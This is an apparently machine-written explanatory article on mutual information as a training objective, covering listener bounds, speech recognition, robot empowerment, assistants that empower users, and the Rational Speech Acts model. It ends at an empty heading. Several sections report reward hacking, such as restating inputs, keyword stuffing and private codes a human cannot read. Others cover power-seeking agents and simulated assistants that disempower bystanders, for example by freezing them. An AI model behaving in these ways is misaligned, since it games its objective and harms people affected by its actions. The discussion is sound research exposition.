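# Mutual information between instruction and output as a training objective

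## What it means for an output to be informative about its input

In information theory, mutual information measures how much, on average, seeing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. To use it as a training objective, researchers treat a system's input as one variable and its output as the other, and reward the system when the output reveals which input it received. The input and output may be a typed instruction and a reply, a photograph and a caption, or an arbitrary number given to a robot and the way the robot moves.

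People want such an objective partly because training on likelihood alone pushes a model toward outputs that fit any input. Most language models are trained on likelihood, which means training raises the probability they give to the text in their data. In chatbots this produces replies that *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (Zhang, Galley and colleagues, 2018) calls "safe but bland". Suppose a message has a hundred specific replies, each with a probability of 0.9%, and one generic reply with a probability of 10%. Nine people in ten would write something specific, but the generic reply is still the single most probable one, and it will probably be the most probable reply to the next message too.

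The other attraction of this objective is that it needs neither human ratings, which are expensive, nor automatic checkers, which exist only for tasks with checkable answers, such as arithmetic. Nam, Li and Jaques (2026) argue in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* that models need a training signal that depends on neither. The only label the objective needs is which prompt produced which response, and whoever runs the training already knows this. But that label doesn't show whether the response was good, which causes most of the difficulties in this subject.

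### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is the natural logarithm. Four equally likely instructions have an entropy of 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions are enough to find out which one it is. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains about Y, on average, once X is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

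I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

If X is the input and Y the output, the mutual information H(Y) − H(Y|X) is high when outputs vary a lot across inputs (high H(Y)) but little for any one input (low H(Y|X)). Variety alone is not enough, because a system that picks its replies at random has a high H(Y) but an equally high H(Y|X), so the difference is zero. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) uses this idea to choose among prompt templates for a language model without labelled answers.

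Mutual information is symmetric, so I(X;Y) also equals H(X) − H(X|Y), which is how much seeing the output reduces uncertainty about the input. An output therefore cannot carry more information about the input than the input's entropy.

The pointwise mutual information between an input x and an output y is log p(y|x) − log p(y). It is positive when the input makes the output more likely than it usually is, zero when the input doesn't change the output's probability, and negative when the input makes the output less likely. Mutual information is the average of this quantity over the input-output pairs the system produces.

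Conditional mutual information, I(Y;C|X), measures how much the output Y reveals about one part of the input, C, when the rest, X, is already known. Nam and colleagues give the example of a user who types "Explain random variables", where the system also has a note saying whether the user is a mathematician with a PhD or a seventh-grader who has just met probability. If the two are equally likely, an explanation that ignores the note carries 0 bits about it, and one clearly pitched at the right reader carries 1 bit. Repeating the note would also give the full bit, while repeating the question would add nothing because the question is already known.

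### Four instructions

Take a system that receives one of four instructions, each a quarter of the time:

- Name the capital of Japan.
- Name the city that hosted the 1964 Summer Olympics.
- Multiply 7 by 8.
- Name the gas that plants take in for photosynthesis.

The correct answers are "Tokyo", "Tokyo", "56" and "carbon dioxide". If the system always replies "Good question!", its output carries 0 bits of information about the instruction because it never varies.

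If the model always answers correctly, the instruction fully determines the output, so H(Y|X) is zero and the mutual information equals H(Y). "Tokyo" appears half the time and the other two answers a quarter each, so H(Y) is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. The pointwise mutual information is 2 bits for "56", which identifies the instruction, but only 1 bit for "Tokyo", which leaves two candidates. That ambiguity occurs half the time, so the average is half a bit below the 2 bits needed to identify the instruction.

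If the system repeats each instruction instead of following it, every instruction gives a different output. The mutual information is then 2 bits, the maximum, which is higher than when the system answers correctly. It is also 2 bits if the system replies to each instruction with its own arbitrary code word, say "blip", "dax", "wug" or "fep".

Wrong answers need not lower the mutual information either. If the system answers "carbon dioxide" to the multiplication and "56" to the question about plants, the mutual information is still 1.5 bits, because the formula depends only on which inputs the outputs distinguish. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), who use the measure in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, likewise warn that a strong association between prompt and response does not make the response appropriate.

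The system could gain the last half bit and still answer correctly. Replying "Tokyo, the capital" to one question and "Tokyo, in 1964" to the other scores 2 bits, and is arguably a better pair of answers. Replying "Tokyo" to one and "Tokyo!" to the other also scores 2 bits.

The gap is small here only because the example has few possible inputs. If the input is one of a thousand equally likely yes-or-no questions, its entropy is about 10 bits. A correct one-word answer gives at most 1 bit of information about which question was asked, while a restatement of the question gives all 10.

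### Scoring, choosing and training

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x, written p(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens. For example, a three-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. A model can use the same calculation to score a reply that someone else wrote.

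The other term in the pointwise formula, p(y), is harder to compute because it is the probability of the reply averaged over every prompt the system might receive. Nobody can calculate that average for a real language model, so Oyama and colleagues substitute the probability that the model gives the reply after an empty prompt. On a subset of 26 models, they compared the resulting estimates of mutual information with estimates from shuffled prompts and found a positive correlation. This supports using the substitute to compare models, but does not show that the two estimates match.

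Such a score can be used for selection or for training. In selection, the unchanged model writes several candidates and the one that scores best is kept. Training changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Selection can do only limited damage, since every candidate is something the model would have written anyway, but training doesn't have this limit. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tried both with one score on one chatbot in *DIALOGPT*. Picking the best of 16 candidates gave more varied replies, whereas training on the score tended to produce a model that repeated the user's message.

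### The listener bound

Training needs a score that someone can actually compute. Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, supplied one, and most of the methods in this field use it or a relative of it. Their derivation starts from the second form of mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Writing out the conditional entropy gives

I(X;Y) = H(X) + E[log p(x|y)],

where E is the average over the inputs and outputs that occur. Here p(x|y) is the probability that an ideal observer, who knew exactly how the system behaves, would assign to the input x after seeing the output y. Computing it requires the same impossible sum over all inputs as before.

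So Barber and Agakov replace it with a model q(x|y) of one's own choosing. Any model that scores possible inputs given an output is a *listener*. The replacement is safe because of a standard fact about the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another as the average, under the first, of the logarithm of their ratio. It is never negative. Applied to p(x|y) and q(x|y), this means that E[log p(x|y)] is at least E[log q(x|y)], and therefore

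I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) + E[log q(x|y)].

The shortfall is exactly the KL divergence from p(x|y) to q(x|y), averaged over outputs, as Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, write it out. The bound is exact when the listener matches the ideal observer. And because H(X) depends only on which inputs the experimenter sends, it is a constant, and raising the bound comes down to raising log q(x|y): the log-probability that the listener gives to the true input. (InfoNCE, a related bound common in work on language models, compares the true pair with a batch of K alternatives and can never exceed log K.)

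### Fixed and co-trained listeners

Barber and Agakov maximise the bound by alternating two steps. They adjust the generator, the system that produces the outputs, without changing the listener, then refit the listener to the generator's current outputs without changing the generator. They repeat these steps until neither the generator nor the listener changes. A *co-trained listener* is refitted in this way as the generator trains, while a *fixed listener* keeps the same parameters throughout.

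Suppose the fixed listener for the four instructions is a competent reader of English who ignores punctuation. It assigns 97% probability to the instruction that a reply fits best and 1% to each of the others. If a reply fits two instructions equally well, those two get 49% each and the other two get 1% each. If it fits all four or none, each gets 25%.

| What the system does | Mutual information (bits) | Bound with the fixed listener | Bound with a listener refitted to the system |
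|---|---|---|---|
| Gives one generic reply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers correctly | 1.5 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| Answers correctly, with "Tokyo!" for one question | 2 | 1.46 | 2 |
| Swaps "56" and "carbon dioxide" | 1.5 | −1.84 | 1.5 |
| Restates the instruction | 2 | 1.96 | 2 |
| Replies in code words | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With the fixed listener, code words and the exclamation mark add nothing to the score, and swapped answers lower it sharply because the listener assigns high probability to the wrong inputs. The looseness of the bound is useful here, because the listener's model of English makes the objective reward correctness, which it otherwise would not. Restating the input still scores highest. Refitting the listener closes the gap between the bound and the mutual information in every case, so the score then depends only on how many inputs the outputs distinguish.

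The generator and the listener trained with it share the same objective. Poole and colleagues contrast this with generative adversarial networks, where two models train against each other. With a shared objective, training does not penalize any code that works for both models. In one of their demonstrations, Barber and Agakov compressed 30 images of the digits 1 and 8, each with 196 input values, through seven noisy on-off units, and trained a decoder alongside. The firing patterns would mean nothing to a person, but the decoder could rebuild the digits from repeated samples, which is all that compression requires. Such a code is a problem when the output is supposed to be a sentence, because people need to understand it too.

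The table lists outcomes the bound permits, but training may never reach them. If the generator starts out writing fluent English and the listener starts out reading it, the generator might take a long time to drift into a code, or might not drift at all. Real fixed listeners are also neural networks with quirks, so a generator that trains against one for long enough can find high-scoring outputs that read badly.

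A language model can also act as its own listener. By Bayes's rule, log p(y|x) − log p(y) equals log p(x|y) − log p(x), so a reply's pointwise mutual information also measures how much the reply raises the log probability of the prompt. The listener stays fixed if these probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model, but changes during training if they come from the model being trained. Nam and colleagues used a frozen copy because they hypothesized that a changing listener invites reward hacking, in which the score rises without a matching improvement in behaviour.

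### Reward, reference model and KL penalty

A reward is a number that the training procedure attaches to an output, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to raise its average. With a listener, the natural reward is log q(x|y). Few people train a language model on a reward alone, however. They also keep a *reference model*, the model as it was before this training, and subtract a *KL penalty* that grows as the new model's output distribution moves away from the reference model's:

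average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model).

The number β sets how heavily moving is penalised. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models with human preferences, describes this penalty as the most popular safeguard in such training as of 2026, and says that optimising a reward too far typically produces nonsensical text.

The best possible model under this objective gives each output the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference model toward high reward. As β shrinks toward zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-reward outputs among those the reference model could produce.

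That last condition matters for restating. Suppose the reference model answers the question about Japan's capital with "Tokyo" 90% of the time and repeats the question back 0.1% of the time, and the reward comes from the fixed listener in the table. The restatement earns about 1 bit more. With β = 1, the trained model still gives more than 400 correct answers for every restatement. With β = 0.1 the two are about equally common, and with β = 0.05 restatements outnumber correct answers by nearly a thousand to one. A code word to which the reference model gives a probability of one in a trillion would need a far weaker penalty, or a far larger reward, to become common. So the KL penalty protects well against gibberish but less well against bad behaviour in fluent English.

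### Four failures

*Restating* is repeating the input instead of acting on it, as the DialoGPT chatbot did when Zhang and colleagues trained it on the listener's score. *Keyword stuffing* is piling up words that identify the input at the expense of grammar or sense. For example, one caption in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) ends with "a terminal window motion position area motionn"; the model that produced it was rewarded with the score of a fixed image-and-text matching network. *Stylistic fingerprinting* is identifying the input through superficial features of the output, such as format or tone. Similarly, robots can learn skills that differ only minutely, which *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) attributes to how easily neural networks pick up small numerical differences. A *private code* is a mapping from inputs to outputs that the listener can decode but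 a human reader cannot. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) describes a case in which a robot arm signals its instruction to a co-trained listener by rising either 9 or 10 centimetres.

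## First uses in speech recognition and robotics, from 1986

### Maximum mutual information in speech recognition

Speech researchers trained models on mutual information decades before anyone tried it on chatbots. A 1980s recogniser combined an acoustic model, which gave the probability p(O|W) of a recording O if the speaker had said the words W, with a language model, which gave the probability p(W) that anyone would say those words. The acoustic model was usually a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unobserved states that each emit a short slice of sound. Engineers normally set its parameters by maximum likelihood, raising p(O|W) for each recording and its correct transcript.

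Bahl, Brown and colleagues (1986), in *Maximum mutual information estimation of hidden Markov model parameters for speech recognition*, instead chose the parameters that maximise the mutual information between the recordings and the words. For a single recording, leaving out a scaling factor, *GMM-Free Flat Start Sequence-Discriminative DNN Training* (2016) gives this criterion (MMI for short) as

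log [ p(O|W) p(W) / Σ p(O|W′) p(W′) ],

where the sum runs over all the word sequences W′ that the speaker might have said, including the correct one. The fraction is the probability that the recogniser gives to the correct transcript once it has the recording. Subtracting log p(W) turns the whole expression into the pointwise mutual information, and since the language model stays fixed during this training, the subtraction makes no difference to which parameters come out best.

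Suppose a speaker says "bat", and the only other candidate is "pat", which is equally common. With one setting of the parameters, the acoustic model gives the recording a probability of 0.010 if the word was "bat" and 0.009 if it was "pat". With another setting, the figures are 0.006 and 0.001. Under maximum likelihood, the first setting is better, because 0.010 is more than 0.006. Under maximum mutual information (MMI), the second is better, because it makes the probability of "bat" given the recording 86%, compared with 53% under the first. Real speech doesn't come from a hidden Markov model and training data is limited, so it helps to use the model's limited capacity to tell words apart. Without those two problems, maximum likelihood would be hard to beat.

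None of the four failures described earlier can occur in speech recognition, because nobody trains the speaker. In the terms of the listener bound, the recogniser is the listener and the human speaker is the generator. The data fix both the recordings and the transcripts, so training cannot make a recording easier to identify by having the speaker add keywords or switch to a code. How much a recording reveals about the words depends on how people talk, and training can only bring the recogniser's estimate closer to that amount.

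The denominator in MMI is a sum over every possible word sequence, which is infeasible to compute. In practice, the sum covers a lattice, a compact graph of the alternatives that an existing recogniser rates as plausible. A competitor missing from the lattice adds nothing to the denominator, so training does nothing to lower its probability. The method therefore depends on a decent recogniser to start from. MMI has remained in use despite this limitation. *A Treatise On FST Lattice Based MMI Training* (2022) counts it among the two most effective ways to train recognisers that combine hidden Markov models with deep networks, and applies it to 18,000 hours of Mandarin and 2,800 hours of English. Dialogue researchers have also borrowed the criterion, and its name, for choosing chatbot replies.

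### Empowerment

A robot differs from a speech recogniser in that its own actions produce the data, so it can change the mutual information itself. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, were looking for a goal that would suit any animal or robot, whatever its body and surroundings. Money, social status and, in the board game Othello, the number of available moves are all worth having before one knows what one will need them for. What they share is control over what can happen next. Klyubin and colleagues measured this control as

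E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S),

where A₁ to Aₙ are the agent's next n actions, S is its sensor reading right after them, and the maximum is over all probability distributions from which the agent could draw its actions. In information theory, such a maximum is the capacity of a channel, the most information that anyone could send through it. Here the channel runs from the agent's actions, through the world, back to the agent's own sensors, and its capacity is the agent's *empowerment*. If an agent has a hundred possible actions but always ends up with the same sensor reading, its empowerment is zero. If it can reliably bring about either of two readings, it has 1 bit.

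Their simplest example is an infinite grid. At each step the agent moves to one of the four neighbouring cells or stays put, and its sensor measures its position. Moves never fail, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the final cell. That entropy is highest when the agent chooses its actions so that every cell within reach is equally likely. The agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so its empowerment is the logarithm of that number.

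The same counting method works for an agent in a corner, where walls block two of the four directions and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent can then reach (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 cells.

| Steps | Open cell | Corner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |
| 5 | 61 cells, 5.93 bits | 21 cells, 4.39 bits |

An agent that moves toward higher empowerment will leave the corner, although nobody programmed it to avoid corners. Klyubin and colleagues found similar behaviour in richer worlds. In a 10 × 10 maze, the cells with the highest 10-step empowerment were roughly those with the shortest average route to all other cells. When they put a box that the agent could push on the open grid, five-step empowerment near the box rose as high as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now choose the box's position as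 well as its own. An immovable box lowered empowerment slightly by blocking some paths. If the sensor did not report the box's position, a pushable box made no difference, because empowerment includes only effects that the agent can perceive.

Empowerment describes what an agent could do, which may be very different from what it does. In their introduction to the subject, *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani stress that the action distribution that attains the maximum is used only to calculate empowerment, and the agent never has to follow it. The 2005 definition also assumes that the agent commits to all n actions in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) favors Capdepuy's later version, in which the agent can react to what it observes as it acts.

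No listener can invent a private code here, because the world determines which sensor readings follow from which actions. But the measure still rewards useless distinctions. In their companion paper, *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv imagine a creature that lives in total darkness. If evolution favoured empowerment, the creature would lose its eyes unless it could produce a flash that they could see. It would then keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not they were useful. The system that earned half a bit by answering "Tokyo!" instead of "Tokyo" was rewarded for a similarly useless distinction.

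A bigger problem is that the formula contains no goal, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out in comparing it with goal-based measures of power. If there is food in the corner of the grid, walking there reduces the agent's two-step empowerment by about 1.1 bits, and the formula does not include any benefit from reaching the food.

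Klyubin and colleagues meant empowerment to guide an agent when all else is equal, as the title of their 2005 paper indicates. They also point out that maximizing empowerment can serve some goals without a separate reward. Once a predator has eaten the agent, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero and it needs no separate reward for staying alive. Similarly, a hungry agent would go to the food if it would otherwise starve within the n steps it looks ahead. But the number of action sequences grows as 5ⁿ, so looking far enough ahead soon takes too much computation. Skill discovery, which descends from empowerment, avoids enumerating these sequences by training a listener.

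### Predictive information

A second group of roboticists left actions out of the formula and looked only at the stream of sensor readings. *Predictive information* is the mutual information between the entire past of such a stream and its entire future, a quantity that Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby had studied in 2001. Ay and colleagues proposed it for robots in *Predictive information and explorative behavior of autonomous robots* (2008), both as a way to classify behaviour and as an objective for developing it. The full quantity is usually impossible to calculate, so most of this work uses a one-step version:

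I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁) = H(Sₜ₊₁) − H(Sₜ₊₁|Sₜ).

The first term is large when the robot's readings vary a lot, and the second is small when each reading makes the next one predictable. A sensor stuck on one value scores 0 bits. A sensor that jumps at random among four values has an entropy of 2 bits but also scores 0, because the current value doesn't help predict the next. If it goes through the same four values in a fixed order, it scores the full 2 bits. In *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (2013), Martius, Der and Ay therefore expected a robot maximising this quantity to behave in many different ways without becoming chaotic.

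Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009) linked robots into chains, gave each segment its own controller and did not let the controllers communicate. When each wheel's controller maximised predictive information, the chain as a whole moved in a more coordinated way, although no one had set coordination as a task. *The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011) accepts that predictive information should rise as a robot learns to behave appropriately, but expresses doubt that maximising it would produce appropriate behaviour.

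In *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013) tested this on simulated tasks. They added predictive information to the task reward with varying weights and compared the results with training on the task reward alone. They also tried adding only the entropy of the readings, which is the variety term without the predictability term.

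The first task was to swing up a pole on a moving cart and keep it balanced, with a reward only while the pole was within 5 degrees of upright. The task conflicts with the added term, because a balanced pole keeps producing the same reading. Across 100 runs per setting, small weights on the term sped up early learning and left final performance about the same, but the differences were not significant. Adding entropy alone worked better, and every weight tested improved both learning speed and final performance.

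In the second task, a six-legged robot learned to walk using a controller known to suit the task and a reward that increased smoothly with distance. Neither addition had a noticeable effect.

The third task placed a six-legged robot inside a walled trap and gave it no reward until it escaped. Its controller had 156 adjustable parameters and no built-in knowledge of walking. The extra reward greatly sped up learning at first, and more so with higher walls. With a weight of 1%, it cut the number of training updates needed to learn to escape from about 500 to 250 with no wall, from 1,100 to 350 with a 10-centimetre wall, and from 5,000 to 1,000 with a 20-centimetre wall. By the end of training, however, the robots with the extra reward did no better than the others, and in some settings did worse.

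The likely explanation is that the extra term gives a robot a reason to try things when it gets no reward until it succeeds, but later keeps rewarding variety when the robot should be settling on what works. Zahedi and colleagues suggest shrinking the term's weight over time, or combining the two rewards by some means other than addition. They had avoided a shrinking weight because they wanted a motivation that never runs out.

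Predictive information did no better than plain entropy on any of the three tasks, so the penalty on unpredictability, the part that makes it mutual information, did not help in these experiments. Zahedi and colleagues suspected that the penalty held back exploration in the cart task, since the pole's motion was already as regular as it could be. They had expected a better result, and concluded that adding one-step predictive information to a task reward is not generally a good idea.

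### Assistants that empower someone else

An assistant that maximises its own control may well take control away from the person it works for. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed to give the assistant credit for the person's empowerment instead. The assistant learns by reinforcement learning from

R = R_original + c × E_human,

where R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, E_human is the person's empowerment in the current situation, and c sets its weight. This turns the absence of a goal from the formula into an advantage. Most assistants have to guess what the person wants and can guess wrong, whereas this one tries to make many outcomes reachable and leaves the choice to the person.

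Du and colleagues first tried this on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, and an assistant that couldn't see the person's goal could move the blocks. They compared it with an assistant that inferred the goal from the person's movements. When the inferring assistant had two candidate goals and one was correct, the person reached the goal in all 100 trials. With every cell as a candidate, success fell to 90% for a person trapped in a corner and 50% for a person trapped in the middle of the grid. With two wrong candidates, it was 92% and 55%. The failures happened when the assistant moved a block onto the true goal, after which the person stood next to it and gave no further clues. The empowering assistant succeeded every time in both positions, but more slowly. From the middle, the person needed 4.8 steps on average, against 2.57 with the inferring assistant when one of its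 two candidates was correct.

They then tested the idea on 20 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. A software copilot could change the player's commands but could not see the landing site. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with a copilot trained only on the game's reward, and 33% of the time when the training reward also included an empowerment term. Players agreed more strongly that the second copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated it higher for leaving them in control, the method's intended effect, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

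Empowerment was too slow to compute during play, so Du and colleagues had the copilot use a substitute, the spread of the lander's final positions over ten random simulated flights. This spread resembles H(S) without H(S|A) subtracted, so random buffeting would count as control. They note that the substitute assumes the same amount of noise everywhere.

The weight c also mattered a great deal. The study's copilot used a weight of 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing a landing altogether. Hovering kept the player's options open, because a lander in steady flight can still go anywhere and one on the ground can't, but the player only wanted to land. Using a small weight works as long as there is a task reward for the empowerment term to supplement.

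### From capacity to actual behaviour

Later work on assistants mostly drops the search for the maximum and computes the mutual information for the person's actual behavior, which researchers call *effective empowerment*. On the open grid, someone who picks two moves at random has an effective empowerment of 3.54 bits, close to the capacity of 3.70. Someone who always walks two cells to the right could turn around at any time, but has 0 bits because their moves are certain. The measure therefore gives them the same value as someone who has no other moves available.

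Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, made use of this property in an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. When the next stretch of code is predictable, the programmer's typing has little effective empowerment, so the assistant may as well write it. When it is unpredictable, the programmer is probably making a decision, and the assistant should stop. In symbols, the effective empowerment of the next token a is at most its entropy given the code so far:

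I(a; future code | code so far) ≤ H(a | code so far).

If the entropy is low, the empowerment must be low too, but empowerment can also be low when entropy is high. For example, the wording of a comment may be hard to predict and still have hardly any effect on the rest of the program.

To train the assistant, Ellis and colleagues took attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems and cut each one at a random point. They then used a language model that had not seen the problem statement to find the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. The assistant learned to produce that continuation and then stop. The method requires no ratings. It is ordinary supervised training on examples selected with an information measure, so the assistant has no score to exploit. The "human" programs in the training set were written by another language model, Gemma 3.

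Gemma also simulated the programmer in tests on 554 competition problems. With an assistant built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the new training more than doubled the share of problems solved, compared with the best alternative. The alternatives included assistants trained to suggest a fixed or random number of tokens, so the gain seems to come from where the assistant stops, not just from training it to be brief.

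The test with people was smaller and its comparison was weaker. Eighteen programmers each used the new assistant and an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would enjoy using more, 78% chose the new assistant. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other model's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from it. The new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other model, and its suggestions were about half as long. Some of the preference may be for an assistant that interrupts less, which other kinds of training could also produce.

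Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that someone could train an assistant to empower itself, and that this would produce a general power-seeker. They answer that their method concerns only the human's empowerment.

### Empowering one person at another's expense

That answer covers the assistant and its user, but the assistant may affect other people too. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander, a second person whom the assistant isn't trying to help. They define an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's effective empowerment, summed over an episode with later steps weighted less, is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

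They also prove that the bystander must end up with less empowerment if the assistant often enough chooses actions that raise the user's present and future empowerment and lower the bystander's. "Often enough" means that the bystander's total loss from these actions exceeds whatever it gains elsewhere. The proof mostly adds up gains and losses, but it shows that the outcome depends on the assistant's choices as well as on whether the surroundings offer an opportunity for harm.

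Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and boxes, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. They trained one assistant on the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
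|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more able assistant trained on empowerment has more ways to help the user without hindering anyone. To explain the 96%, they suppose that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so an assistant trained on empowerment gains less from freezing the bystander.

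Even so, the assistant trained on empowerment did harm in more than a quarter of the layouts at every level of ability. In one, it pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander began boxed into a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user would never need to go there. These are small simulated worlds with simple simulated people, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real assistants would do this. But the results do show that such harm can happen without ill intent or an unusual layout.

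One obvious remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment as well. But each person's influence depends on what the others do, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent definition doesn't carry over directly to several interacting agents. Yang and colleagues tried the simplest version, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user collected significantly less reward. Equal weights were an arbitrary choice, and the mathematics doesn't determine whose influence should count for more. The assistant would also need to know what every bystander can do, which is difficult in a crowded room.

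## Speakers that reason about a listener, from 2012

Words mostly work through a listener, whereas a robot's movements have the same physical effects whether or not anyone understands them. An informative speaker therefore has to anticipate how the listener will interpret the words. The philosopher Paul Grice described this kind of reasoning in the 1970s. Listeners assume that speakers are trying to be helpful, and so read more into words than the words literally mean. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) turned this reasoning into formulas that predict how often people will choose each word and each interpretation. Researchers call this the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model.

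### The model and a worked example

RSA starts from a *literal listener*, who knows which words are true of which objects and nothing else about how people talk. After hearing the word u, this listener rules out every object that u doesn't fit and keeps their prior beliefs about the rest:

L₀(s|u) ∝ P(s) if u is true of s, and 0 otherwise.

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one. The *speaker* has an object s in mind and chooses a word that is likely to lead the literal listener to it:

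S₁(u|s) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(s|u) − C(u)]).

The cost C(u) is the effort of saying u, which may depend on the word's length or rarity. The rationality parameter α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best word. When α is close to zero, the speaker chooses almost at random among the true words, and when it is large, the speaker nearly always chooses the best one. Finally, the *pragmatic listener* assumes that words come from such a speaker and uses Bayes's rule to work out what the speaker had in mind:

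L₁(s|u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u|s).

*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) works through a game with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may say one word, either "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The objects are equally likely, no word is penalized more than another, and α is 1. The table lists every pair in which the word is true of the object.

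| Object | Word | Literal listener picks this object | Speaker picks this word | Pragmatic listener picks this object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | "blue" | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Blue square | "square" | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Blue circle | "blue" | 50% | 33% | 40% |
| Blue circle | "circle" | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Green square | "square" | 50% | 33% | 40% |
| Green square | "green" | 100% | 67% | 100% |

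The word "circle" is twice as likely as "blue" to lead the literal listener to the blue circle, so a speaker who means that object says "circle" 67% of the time and "blue" 33%. "Blue" and "square" work equally well for the blue square, so the speaker says each 50% of the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" assigns a 60% probability to the blue square, because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

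With α = 4, the 60% rises to 89%. Either the cost or the prior can cancel the inference. If the cost of "circle" is log 2 higher than that of "blue", the speaker uses the two words equally often for the blue circle, and the listener's 60% falls to 50%. If the prior makes the blue circle more than one and a half times as likely as the blue square, the blue circle remains the better guess after "blue" when α is 1.

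### What the speaker maximises

The term log L₀(s|u), the log-probability that a listener gives to the true input, is the reward from the listener bound. The speaker's formula also matches the best possible model under a KL penalty, with 1/α as the penalty's weight β and the word costs acting as the reference model. Raising α makes the words more informative. In the game above, where identifying one of the three objects takes 1.58 bits, the mutual information between object and word is 0.92 bits for a speaker who picks true words at random, 1.05 bits with α = 1 and 1.40 bits with α = 4.

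The reasoning can continue, with a speaker who anticipates the pragmatic listener, a listener who anticipates that speaker, and so on. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, proved that each such step raises, or at least never lowers, the sum

H(U|M) + α × E[log L(M|U) − C(U)],

where M is the speaker's meaning and U the word. Alternating between speaker and listener in this way resembles Barber and Agakov's procedure, except that the sum also rewards randomness in the speaker's choice of words. If words cost nothing and the listener has fully adapted to the speaker, the sum equals H(U) + (α − 1) × I(M;U), minus a constant. So information counts in the speaker's favour only when α is above 1.

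Zaslavsky and colleagues also studied a case with as many words as meanings, all meanings equally likely, and every word at least slightly applicable to every meaning. When α is below 1, the best solution is to choose words at random. When α is above 1, the best solution is a perfect code, and any one-to-one pairing of words with meanings scores equally well, whatever the words originally meant. Strict truth conditions rule out most of these codes. If a word is false of an object, the literal listener gives that pair a probability of zero, and further reasoning can't change it.

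People seem to stop after only a few rounds of reasoning. In data from an online game, RSA's predictions fit best after one round and got worse with many more.

### How well the model matches people

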